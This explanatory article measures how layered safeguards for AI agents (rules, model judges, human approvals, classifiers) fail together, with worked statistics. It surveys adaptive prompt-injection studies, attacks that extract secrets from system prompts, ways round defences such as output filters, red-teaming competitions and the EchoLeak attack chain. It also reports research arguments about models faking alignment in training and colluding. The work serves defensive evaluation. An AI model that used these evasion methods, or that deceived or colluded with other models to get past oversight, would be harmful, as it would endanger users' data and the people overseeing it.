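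A similar shift can go unnoticed within a single benchmark. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) tests a method for detecting actions caused by prompt injection. In the code-review scenario, the method caught between 33% and 78% of the harmful cases, depending on the configuration. The combined scores hid this weakness. Another scenario produced many apparent false alarms because the answer key counted file creation as harmless unless an injection had caused it, even though the user had forbidden the agent to create files. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, the method blocked 86 of the 91 actions labeled harmless in that scenario, each time citing the user's prohibition.

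## Measuring whether safeguards fail on the same cases

Most agents have several safeguards, and if each one can block an action, harm gets through only when they all miss. The hypothetical accounting firm's text screen missed 30 of 100 emails with hidden instructions, and its model judge missed 12. If the judge's 12 misses are all among the screen's 30, 12% of the emails get past both, and the screen adds nothing. If their misses don't overlap, no email gets past both. The two miss rates are the same either way, so the firm can't use them to work out how often both safeguards miss.

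### How correlation changes the joint miss rate

To compare two safeguards, a tester runs both on the same harmful cases and records a 1 for each miss and a 0 for each catch. Suppose the first safeguard misses a share p₁ of the cases and the second misses p₂. If the misses are independent, both safeguards miss a share p₁p₂. The covariance is the share they actually both miss minus this product. Dividing it by the standard deviations of the two sets of results, √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)), gives the correlation ρ. Rearranging gives the joint miss rate:

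p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

For the firm, p₁p₂ is 3.6% and the square root is about 0.149.

| Correlation between the misses | Emails that get past both |
|---|---|
| −0.24 | 0% |
| 0 | 3.6% |
| 0.1 | 5.1% |
| 0.3 | 8.1% |
| 0.56 | 12% |

The correlation can't go above 0.56 here, because the joint miss rate can't exceed the judge's miss rate of 12%. If p₁ is the smaller miss rate and p₂ the larger, the maximum correlation is √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁))), which equals 1 only when the two rates are the same. For this firm, even a correlation of 0.5 would mean that the other safeguard also misses nearly every case the judge misses.

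When misses are rare, even a weak correlation between two safeguards' misses greatly increases how often both fail. Two independent safeguards that each miss 1% of cases would both miss 1 case in 10,000. If their misses had a correlation of 0.1, they would both miss about 11 in 10,000.

### Why separately built safeguards fail together

Software engineers once hoped to make programs more reliable by having separate teams write the same program, assuming the teams would make different mistakes. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested this assumption with 27 independently written programs. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

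Eckhardt and Lee had explained the year before that failures coincide because some inputs are difficult for everyone. Littlewood and Miller later showed that deliberately using different methods could, in principle, make failures coincide less often than they would if they were independent.

Both ideas apply to safeguards. Suppose half of a set of malicious emails are plain and half are disguised. The first safeguard misses 2% of the plain ones and 20% of the disguised ones, or 11% overall. The table shows three possible second safeguards that also miss 11% overall. Within each half, the two safeguards' misses are independent.

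| Second safeguard | Misses, plain emails | Misses, disguised emails | Emails that get past both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak on the same emails | 2% | 20% | 2.0% |
| Equally good on both kinds | 11% | 11% | 1.2% |
| Weak on the opposite emails | 20% | 2% | 0.4% |

In the first row, the two safeguards' misses are correlated even though neither safeguard copied anything from the other. The safeguards in the third row let through a fifth as many emails as those in the first, although neither has a lower miss rate on its own.

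### Rules and model judges on the same 560 actions

Security researchers have measured how much protection improves when several antivirus engines examine the same inputs. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, asks a similar question about safeguards for agents.

The test contains 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, and a safeguard should block 560 of them. Yang ran five safeguards on every action: the 174 rules of AgentTrust, which Yang designed, and four model judges (Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5). The actions were fixed in advance, so there was no adaptive attacker.

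Each action came with a human-written description that the judges did not see. In 126 of the 560 dangerous cases, the description contained a word that revealed the answer. When Yang showed the descriptions to a DeepSeek model, it caught all five dangerous actions it had missed in one collection. Anyone who tests a judge should check for similar clues.

| Pair | Miss rates alone | Joint miss rate if independent | Actual joint miss rate |
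|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

Opus alone missed 59 dangerous actions. Adding Haiku halved that number, while adding the rules cut it to seven, even though the rules missed more actions than Haiku did. The correlation between misses was about 0.43 for the two judges, Opus and Haiku, and close to zero for Opus and the rules.

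Yang expresses such results in "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent safeguards that would produce the same joint miss rate if each had the stack's average miss rate. The average is the geometric mean, g, which for two safeguards is the square root of the product of their miss rates. Since n independent safeguards would have a joint miss rate of gⁿ, the number of layers is:

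n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

The two judges, Haiku and Opus, are equivalent to about 1.3 independent layers, since g is 0.105 and n = ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) = 1.32. For the rules and Opus, g is √(0.134 × 0.105) = 0.119, so n = ln(0.0125) / ln(0.119) = 2.06, or about two independent layers.

Adding more judges helped surprisingly little. The three Claude judges together missed 26 actions, whereas the rules plus any one of those judges missed between 7 and 10. Combining judges from different vendors didn't help much either. Pairs of Claude judges were worth 1.21 to 1.32 layers, and pairs of DeepSeek and one of the four original judges were worth 1.31 to 1.43.

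### How far the result holds

Yang repeated the test with fixed versions of the Claude models. Miss rates changed a great deal. Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 dangerous actions, whereas Sonnet 5 had missed 95 in the main test. But the judges' misses still overlapped heavily with each other and hardly at all with the rules' misses.

The repeat was necessary partly because the service had answered 50 of the 112 batches of requests for Opus 5 with Opus 4.8. For 36 of those batches, the only sign of the switch was the response field that names the model. A team that doesn't record this field may be measuring a different safeguard from the one it chose.

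The close match between 1.4% and 1.3% is weaker evidence than it looks. The 560 actions come from three collections, and the rules missed 46 of the 87 dangerous actions (53%) in the cloud and infrastructure collection. They missed only about 6% in the other two, but the project had tuned the rules on one of those and added rules after seeing failures on the other. Opus did well on the cloud actions, so pooling the collections makes the two safeguards look more complementary than they are within each one. Within the collections, the odds that Opus missed an action were about twice as high if the rules had missed it too, though with only seven shared misses, this could be chance.

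Yang concludes that the study detected no correlation between rules and judges, not that it established independence. Three of the four pairs of rules and a judge had too little data to pass the planned test of independence, even if their misses had been independent.

The result was weaker on another research team's collection of risky shell scripts, where every safeguard missed most of them. For pairs of rules and a judge, the failures were about midway between complete overlap and independence. For pairs of judges, the failures still overlapped more.

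### What an additional safeguard contributes

A company that already runs three judges needs to know how many of their shared misses a new safeguard would stop. All three Claude judges missed the same 32 dangerous actions, if a referral to a person counts as a miss. The table shows how each possible addition handles those 32.

| Addition | Its own miss rate | Shared misses it stops |
|---|---|---|
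| 174 rules | 13.9% | 28 of 32 |
| The same rules plus a pack of cloud rules | 11.1% | 28 of 32 |
| GPT-5.5 as a fourth judge | 9.8% | 13 of 32 |
| A different engine with 50 patterns | 85.7% | 2 of 32 |

GPT-5.5 has the lowest miss rate but stops fewer than half as many cases as the rules do, so choosing it for its accuracy would have been a mistake here.

The cloud pack cut the rules' own misses by 20% but made no difference to the stack, because all four judges had already caught every additional action the pack stopped in the cloud collection. A vendor could truthfully advertise more rules and a better detection rate, and a customer with these judges would be no safer, though a customer with no judges would have benefited. Yang tested only one such pack and warns against assuming that new rules are always redundant.

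The pack also made the rules look more correlated with the judges. It caught actions that the rules had missed but the judges had already caught, so the judges had missed a larger share of the rules' remaining misses. In the cloud collection, the range for pairs of the rules and a judge fell from 1.68–2.03 layers to 1.51–1.81, although the same number of actions got past each pair as before. A company that tried only to minimise correlation would have rejected the pack, even though it was a harmless improvement.

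Independent failures can't make up for a safeguard that is weak in the relevant domain. The rules miss 53% of dangerous cloud actions, so even if their misses were unrelated to a judge's, they would let through about half of the dangerous cloud actions the judge misses.

### Counting a referral to a person

A judge in this test could ask for human review instead of allowing or blocking an action. GPT-5.5 did this for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, far more often than the other safeguards. Yang found that five conclusions depended on whether these requests counted as catches.

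| Result | Referral counts as caught | Referral counts as missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Its correlation with the other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | At least 0.33 |
| Shared misses of the Claude judges that it stops | 21 | 13 |
| Layers when paired with a Claude judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |
| Comparisons in which rules plus a judge significantly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

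Yang calls these "reversals", though some are differences of degree. All five favour GPT-5.5 when referrals count as catches. A vendor using this method could lower its published miss rate simply by having its judge refer more actions to people.

Which method is right depends on whether anyone reviews the referrals and how often that person stops a dangerous action.

### People and a classifier on the same commands

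Anthropic has measured this for permission prompts. In its study, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and each saw one permission prompt that showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Auto mode's judge reviewed the same commands.

Anthropic published the totals for each side and the number that only one side blocked. The rest of the table follows by subtraction.

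| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Judge allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The judge missed 116 commands (11%), the testers missed 910 (86%), and both missed 110. If the misses had been independent, both would have missed about 100. Letting a person veto what the judge allows would therefore have reduced the dangerous commands that got through from 116 to 110.

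The correlation of 0.09 is further from independence than it looks, because with such unequal miss rates it couldn't have been higher than 0.14. The testers blocked 15% of the commands that the judge blocked but only 5% of those it missed. Even if their misses had been completely independent of the judge's, the testers would have caught only about 16 of the judge's 116 misses, because they caught so little overall.

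The number of multiplication-equivalent layers, n, is misleading here too. It is 1.92 for the testers and the judge, almost as high as for the rules and Opus. The joint miss rate can't exceed the smaller of the two individual miss rates, so n can't be lower than ln(smaller miss rate) / ln(g). This minimum is 1.88 for the testers and the judge, so a score of 1.92 means their misses overlap almost completely. The minimum for the rules and Opus is 1.06. Yang therefore recommends publishing the minimum next to the score.

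The order in which the safeguards act also matters. The joint miss rate assumes that either the judge or the person can stop the action. Some agents instead ask a person to decide only when the judge objects, so a dangerous command gets through if the judge allows it or if the person overrules the judge. If people had approved the same commands under this arrangement, 916 of the 1,053 would have run: the 116 that the judge allowed and the 800 that it would have blocked but the testers approved. People would probably be more careful with a command that a judge had flagged, so they should approve fewer than those 800, but counting every referral as a catch assumes that they would approve none.

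The testers may also have behaved differently from developers working on their own projects, who know what they could lose. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so tiredness or habit clearly had an effect. A person who sees one prompt a week might do much better. But Ghanem points out that someone who reads the machine's verdict before forming an opinion is no longer an independent check.

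### Three quantities that look like one correlation

In Yang's test, all the safeguards examined the same fixed actions. Measuring correlation is harder when the attacker adapts to each safeguard. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) studied this with seven safeguards for chatbots, including a separate guard model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, filters for unusual text, and probes that read the chatbot's internal activity. An automated attack optimised its prompts against each safeguard separately to try to make the chatbot comply with 100 harmful requests.

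Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities that are easy to confuse.

| What stays the same | What the result describes | Use of the joint-miss formula |
|---|---|---|
| The harmful request, but each safeguard faces a prompt written to defeat it | Whether the same requests get past both safeguards | Does not apply |
| The exact prompt | Whether both safeguards miss the same input | Applies |
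| Nothing, because the attacker targets the complete stack | How often the stack fails in practice | Cannot predict it |

Suppose an attacker wants instructions for making a weapon, and one prompt for them gets past a filter while a different prompt gets past a guard model. The request counts as a shared weakness in the first sense. But if the filter would block the second prompt and the guard model would block the first, neither prompt gets past a stack that uses both. The attacker would need a third prompt that gets past both safeguards, and the separate tests don't show whether one exists.

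The high correlations for requests don't show that the safeguards share blind spots, because similar correlations appear with no safeguards at all. Among the 15 pairs that did not include the guard model, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the same attack three times on the chatbot without safeguards. Some requests succeeded repeatedly and others rarely did, so the results of any two runs were correlated too, at 0.62 on average. None of the 15 pairs exceeded this average by more than the measurement uncertainty.

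The correlation therefore seems to come mostly from differences in how difficult the requests are. When Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for difficulty, measured by how often each request succeeded against the undefended chatbot, the average correlation fell by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. A second statistical method attributed 83% of the correlation to difficulty. On another chatbot that was harder to attack, difficulty accounted for only 34%, so other teams can't assume the same share for their own systems.

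The guard model's correlations with the other safeguards were much lower, at 0.01 to 0.11, but only because it stopped nearly everything and left few misses to compare. Under a different attack, in which a language model rewrites the request, 19% of attempts against the guard model succeeded, up from 3%. A low correlation measured with one kind of attack may not hold for another.

Results for identical prompts can also mislead. One of the filters and one of the probes had a correlation of 1.00 across 800 prompts because neither blocked any of them, so whether an attack succeeded depended entirely on the chatbot. On the second chatbot, another probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts but barely changed which attacks succeeded, because most of the blocked prompts would have failed anyway. Also running every prompt without safeguards reveals both problems.

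### Where the two studies agree and differ

Yang compares the judges' correlations with those in a study of seven chatbot safeguards, where the correlations ranged from 0.30 to 0.75. That study is an earlier version of the one by Alotaibi and Ahmed, with a different title and two additional authors.

Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that an earlier version of their paper described safeguards as failing on the same inputs when the inputs were different. That version also used the same random numbers in separate attack searches, which could make the searches produce identical prompts and so exaggerate the correlation. Yang says that the judges reproduce the size of the earlier correlations, but this isn't a replication, because Yang's figures are for identical actions and the earlier ones are for requests.

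Both studies found that safeguards built on language models tend to fail together, and that difficult cases explain a large but uncertain part of this. Yang attributes between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess shared misses to difficulty, depending on how the analysis measures difficulty and counts referrals. The cause doesn't change the current joint miss rate, but it affects how to reduce it. If some actions are hard for every judge, replacing one judge with another will help little, and the company needs a permission limit or a safeguard that uses different information.

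The studies differ on how useful correlations between pairs of safeguards are. Yang recommends using them to choose safeguards of different kinds, then testing the whole stack. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that a designer couldn't use them to tell which safeguards were near-substitutes. This may be because their study had no counterpart to Yang's rules, which caught most of the dangerous actions on their own. The only safeguard in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study that used no model blocked just 7 of the 800 prompts.

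Neither study tested an attacker who adapts while using prompt injection against an agent, so it is unknown whether rules and judges would still complement each other if someone searched for actions that both miss. Both studies recommend measuring the complete stack. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked six safeguards together, 57% of attempts succeeded, whereas separate tests had predicted 47%.

### Weaknesses that training methods may share

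An agent's training is also a safeguard, since a well-trained agent may ignore a malicious instruction or refuse a dangerous task. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask whether alignment techniques, which are methods for making models behave as intended, would fail under the same conditions.

If ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, it is still 10%.

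Dung and Mai compared seven techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models:

- *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
- *Reinforcement learning from AI feedback* uses ratings from another model that follows written principles.
- *Weak-to-strong generalisation* trains a more capable model with supervision from a less capable one.

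They judged all three techniques to be vulnerable to five of the seven conditions: a model that pretends to share its developers' goals during training; behaviour that changes dangerously in situations unlike the training; very large or sudden gains in capability; tasks whose results are as hard to check as to produce; and emergent misalignment, in which narrow further training makes a model misbehave much more widely. The two techniques that use AI supervision are also vulnerable to collusion between models.

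Other techniques have different weaknesses. Dung and Mai find that representation engineering, which changes a model's internal activity directly, is vulnerable to only two of the conditions they analyze. Debate, in which two models argue in front of a human judge, could help with one of these conditions, deception during training. They therefore consider representation engineering and debate a promising combination, if they turn out to be compatible.

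Dung and Mai make clear that this is an argument rather than a measurement. In the coverage matrix's terms, every cell is "mapped" but not "tested". Some cells are also debatable. For example, their table marks iterated amplification, which builds up a capable model from supervised subtasks, as safe from deception and collusion, but their text says it may be prone to both. Counting the shared conditions also doesn't show how likely each one is. The argument is still a good reason not to multiply failure rates for techniques that rely on the same kind of training.

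Ghanem similarly argues that models checking each other's work may not make independent errors even when they come from different companies, because they may have learned from much of the same public data. Ghanem proposes a test that also suits an agent and its judge. The tester divides the judge's miss rate on the agent's own dangerous actions by its miss rate on dangerous actions from an independent source. A ratio well above 1 suggests that the judge tends to overlook the agent's particular mistakes.

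Auto mode's March 2026 miss rate for Claude's own overreaching was about three times its miss rate for synthetic data leaks, but these are different kinds of harm. A fair test would need the same kinds of action from both sources.

### Collecting the results

Logs from everyday use are a poor source for these calculations. If the text screen blocks an email, the judge never examines what the agent would have done with it, so the accounting firm can't tell whether the judge would have caught it too. The firm therefore needs a test in which every safeguard examines every case, even after another has blocked it.

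The firm should also keep the result for each case, not only the totals. It can then count the shared misses instead of calculating them from a formula. With three or more safeguards, counting is the only option, because the correlations between pairs don't determine how often all of them miss.

Shared misses are rare when the safeguards complement each other, so estimating their rate requires a large test. Seven shared misses in 560 cases give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6% to 2.6%. In one of Yang's three collections, no dangerous action got past both the rules and a judge, but the collection contained only 129 dangerous actions, so the true rate of shared misses could still be as high as about 2.3%.

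The same test should include harmless cases, because safeguards that make different errors can catch more attacks together but also block more legitimate work. A harmless action goes ahead only if no safeguard blocks it, so two safeguards with false-alarm rates f₁ and f₂ together block a share of harmless actions equal to f₁ + f₂ minus the share that both block. If each blocks 5% of harmless actions, together they block 5% if they always block the same ones, and almost 10% if their errors are independent.

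Even a count of refusals from separate runs can be too low if safeguards affect each other. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested their seven safeguards on 100 harmless prompts. When the safeguards ran one at a time, the chatbot refused 60 of the prompts with at least one of them. When all seven ran together, it refused 83, including 23 that it had answered with each safeguard on its own. Some of the safeguards alter the prompt or the chatbot's instructions, which changes what the others examine.

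## Attacking the whole system with opponents who adapt

Yang's test used the same 560 dangerous actions for every safeguard. A real attacker can adapt by observing how the defence responds and changing the attack, for example by rewording a blocked email and sending it again. A fixed set of attacks therefore tends to overstate protection. Developers can also tune a safeguard to the attacks in the set, and those attacks were usually designed for older systems without that safeguard.

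### Twelve defences under fixed and adaptive attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, measured the difference for 12 published defences. Some add instructions or markers to the text the model reads. For example, spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Others train the model on examples of attacks, screen text with a separate classifier, or run a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

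For each defence, the researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work. For some defences, they ran an automated search in which a language model proposed wordings, a program tried them on the defended agent, and the most promising ones went into the next round, for up to 800 attempts. For others, they trained an attacking model by trial and error. They also held a competition with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants.

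Most of the defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A fixed attack succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

The results for individual models vary more than these figures show. The table covers 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks such as handling email and booking travel.

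| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (classifier) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

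The 1% comes from a different model, a version of Llama with extra training against prompt injection. With Spotlighting added, the search still succeeded against it in 99% of scenarios. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never worked even without a defence, so it could not show whether any defence helped. The search results suggest that Spotlighting helped somewhat on this model. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to raise the success rates on GPT-5 Mini too.

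The classifiers also made agents much less useful. Protect AI's detector reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%, and the attack search still succeeded 90% of the time.

The human competitors beat every challenge. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favors the people, because many of them tried each scenario and the search ran only once. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%.

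The study left out agents that settle their plan before reading any untrusted text, because that design would make injected instructions fail in most of the study's scenarios. Its results therefore apply only to defences meant to recognise or resist malicious text.

### What an adaptive test has to specify

An adaptive attacker could be a program that makes ten attempts or a team of experts with months to work. A result means little unless the tester states what the attacker knew, how much effort they could put in, what counted as success and which safeguards were running.

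The attacker in a test should know how the defence works, because real attackers can often buy the product or read about it. One defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls. On one model, the search for attacks broke MELON in 76% of scenarios without information about this check and in 95% with a full description of it.

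A test can look adaptive even if its attacks weren't adapted to the defence. Fujinuma, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents*, studied malicious instructions hidden in skills. Rephrasing the instructions, through an automated search and translation into two languages, raised the share of successful attacks from 55.8% to 81.4% on 43 cases. These cases were chosen partly because the new phrasings worked well on them. Adding a second model that filters each skill before the agent reads it cut the share to 18.6%. But the search had run against an agent without the filter, so the 18.6% doesn't show how well the filter would stop attacks designed to get past it.

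An attacker's budget includes its ability as well as the number of attempts. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues had 16 AI agents share notes while they searched for prompt injections (*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, 2026). When the agents used smaller Gemini models, the target, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted in all or nearly all of 100 scenarios, with 150 attempts allowed in each. When the agents used Gemini 4 Argon itself, the target resisted in 87 scenarios with 150 attempts and in only 66 with 320. Reporting only the results from the smaller attacking models would have made Gemini 4 Argon look almost immune.

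The definition of success matters just as much. Kurakin and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent called a particular tool unrelated to the user's request, with almost exactly the right details. Most of these actions were harmless, such as recording someone's blood pressure while the user was booking a tutor. A harmless action tests whether the agent follows a stranger's instructions, because the agent has no reason to refuse it as dangerous. The 34 failures therefore don't estimate how often someone could steal data.

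Automated scoring can also go wrong. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacking model sometimes learned to score highly without achieving the attack's purpose, so they checked the successful attacks by hand.

Finally, the test should include every safeguard that runs in everyday use. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that Google runs outside the model, so their study tested Gemini rather than a Google product.

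For the accounting firm's email agent, the tester might receive the model judge's instructions and a list of the agent's permissions. The tester could then send up to 200 emails in each of 30 scenarios. An attack would count as successful if client data reached an address outside the firm. All four safeguards would be in place, including the employee who approves attachments.

### Nine configurations and one that leaked nothing

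In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets, such as a database access code, in a chatbot's instructions. An automated attacker then tried to extract them by sending ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds. It kept and rewrote the most successful messages, and tried new approaches when it got stuck. It sent more than 20,000 messages across nine configurations.

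| Configuration | First severe leak |
|---|---|
| No defence | Round 9 |
| Screen on incoming messages (fixed patterns and a model) | Round 39 |
| Instructions never to reveal credentials | Round 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | Round 84 |
| Instructions that rank the developer above the user | Round 247 |
| Security rules before and after the user's text | Round 277 |
| All of these defences together | None in 500 rounds, but 23 minor leaks |
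| Output filter alone | No leaks in three runs of 500 rounds |
| Output filter and all the other defences | No leaks in three runs of 500 rounds |

After 25 rounds, only the chatbot with no defence had leaked everything. The attacker typically made little progress for a long time and then suddenly succeeded, so a short test would have made several weak defences look strong.

Deep and colleagues conclude that every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. This is true if any leak counts as a break, but the combination of defences without the output filter never scored above 0.10 on their scale, where revealing a single secret scores 0.30. That combination leaked the equivalent of the chatbot's name or two short phrases from its instructions, but no secret that the scoring could recognise.

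The output filter is ordinary software that blocks a reply if it contains text from the chatbot's instructions. Even with no other defence, the chatbot leaked nothing in 15,000 attempts. The filter has an advantage over a screen on incoming messages because it only has to look for a few secrets, rather than the endless ways to ask for them.

The result is much narrower than it sounds, because the program that scored the attacks looked for leaks in nearly the same way as the filter. If the chatbot had spelled out a secret letter by letter or encoded it, the reply could have passed the filter and scored zero. The attacker used these scores to decide which messages to develop, so it might have discarded a successful attack. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both the filter and the scoring miss disguised leaks. In Jansen's terms, the 15,000 attempts show that the filter is correct, but not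 that it is effective.

The chatbot also had no tools, and each attack was a single message. An agent can delete a database or email a file without a secret appearing in its reply. Specifying what a filter should look for is also easier with three access codes than with thousands of changing client records. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the paper recommends the company's product.

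They also tested three undefended models with their makers' usual safety settings on. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 leaked everything within ten rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its worst leak. But each model was attacking itself, so Claude may have lasted longer because it defended better or because it attacked less effectively.

### Success after repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

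1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If an attack works 1% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance that it works at least once in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Attempts usually aren't equally likely to succeed, because some targets are much easier than others. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time in 10 of 100 scenarios and never in the other 90. The average success rate is 1%, but 100 attempts at each scenario would break about 10 of them, not the 63 predicted by a formula that gives every attempt an independent 1% chance. An attacker who improves with practice, however, can succeed more often than the formula predicts.

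The table compares the formula with real tests. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the figures for Claude Opus 4.5, which come from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. The blog Superalign quotes the figures for Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks.

| Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula's prediction |
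|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, very strong prompt injections | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, very strong prompt injections | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6 operating a computer's screen, safeguards off | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| Qwen chatbot with a layered defence | 9.7% | 45.0% after 10 | 64% |

The formula overestimates every time, which suggests that some scenarios are very hard to break. But the single-attempt figure is even more misleading for anyone who faces a persistent attacker. For Opus 4.6, safeguards reduced the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. In a separate set of constrained coding tasks, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts, with or without safeguards. A single figure for Opus 4.6 would not show how much the results differ between the two sets of tasks.

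The last row is from *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026), in which an attacker had up to ten tries to get each of 300 harmful answers from two small chatbots. The 9.7% is for fixed prompts, but the adaptive attacker's first attempts succeeded about as often. Most of the increase came from trying again rather than from studying the replies. In a sample of 100 requests to the chatbot with the layered defence, fixed prompts succeeded on 11, an attacker who couldn't see the replies succeeded on 41, and one who could see them succeeded on 48.

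Repeated attempts can also change which defence looks best. On the second chatbot, a Llama model, fixed prompts succeeded 7% of the time against Spotlighting and 8% against a safety reminder placed after the user's message. After ten attempts, the rates were 31.3% and 16.3%, so Spotlighting went from slightly better to about twice as easy to beat.

Developers differ in how much they publish about repeated attacks. A VentureBeat comparison from the time of GPT-5.2 found that Anthropic reported attack success rates for 1 to 200 attempts, while OpenAI and Google reported no equivalent figures. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol gives an average success rate of 3.77% for instructions hidden in material the agent reads, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. A buyer can't tell from this average alone how often repeated attacks would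 succeed. Over 100 attempts, attackers would break no more than 3.77% of scenarios if the same few failed every time, but about 98% if every attempt were independent.

Kurakin and colleagues have since reported such figures for Gemini. The success rate against Gemini 4 Argon was 13% after 150 attempts and 34% after 320. A constant chance of success per attempt would have given about 26% after 320. The attackers may have learned as they went, but with only 100 scenarios, the difference could also be due to chance.

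Opus 4.5 and 4.6 are no longer Anthropic's latest models. The system cards for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also cover prompt injection, and no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in the August test of auto mode. The older percentages are therefore more useful for showing how attackers' success rate rises as they keep trying than for estimating today's risk.

### Public competitions

Competitions bring in many more attackers than a developer could hire. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Gray Swan held in late 2025 with support from AI companies and government institutes. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

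An attack counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and its final reply met the scenario's other conditions, which nearly always included hiding the attack from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those met the other conditions. Concealment matters because a user who notices an attack may be able to limit the damage. For an irreversible payment, however, the 16% rate is more relevant.

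The overall success rate also depends on which attempts are counted. It is 3.2% for all attempts, but 12.8% for the 67,634 that participants submitted for judging. Participants could watch an attack fail and decide not to submit it.

Participants broke 13 of the 37 main scenarios against Opus 4.5, even though only about one attempt in 200 succeeded. They broke all 37 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably more resistant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a difficult science test, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues think that how a developer trains its models matters more than how capable they are.

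When tried on the other models, attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had broken Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A vendor that tests its agent only with attacks developed on weaker models may therefore learn little about how well it is protected.

The competition has continued with new scenarios and models. It ran several more times in 2026, most recently in August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. Kurakin and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of attacks carried over from the competition now work on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But those attacks are a fixed set, and the researchers' own adaptive attackers broke Gemini 4 Argon in 34 of 100 scenarios.

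In the original competition, the organisers asked vendors to switch off the filters around their models. A newer Gray Swan bug bounty, which the Beam report also describes, pays people to attack production agents, including the software around the model, so its results are closer to what a customer needs to know.

### EchoLeak, one attack past several protections

In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. One crafted email could get past three different kinds of protection and leak data that Copilot had access to. A classifier screened incoming text for injected instructions, a filter removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers, and a browser policy limited which sites the page could contact. Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers.

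The system had at least three layers of protection, with no obvious weakness in common. But an attacker can study each layer separately and combine the gaps into one chain that may work repeatedly. Multiplying the three layers' miss rates on ordinary attacks would greatly underestimate the risk from that chain. Having several layers still helped in one respect, because closing any one of the gaps would have stopped this attack.

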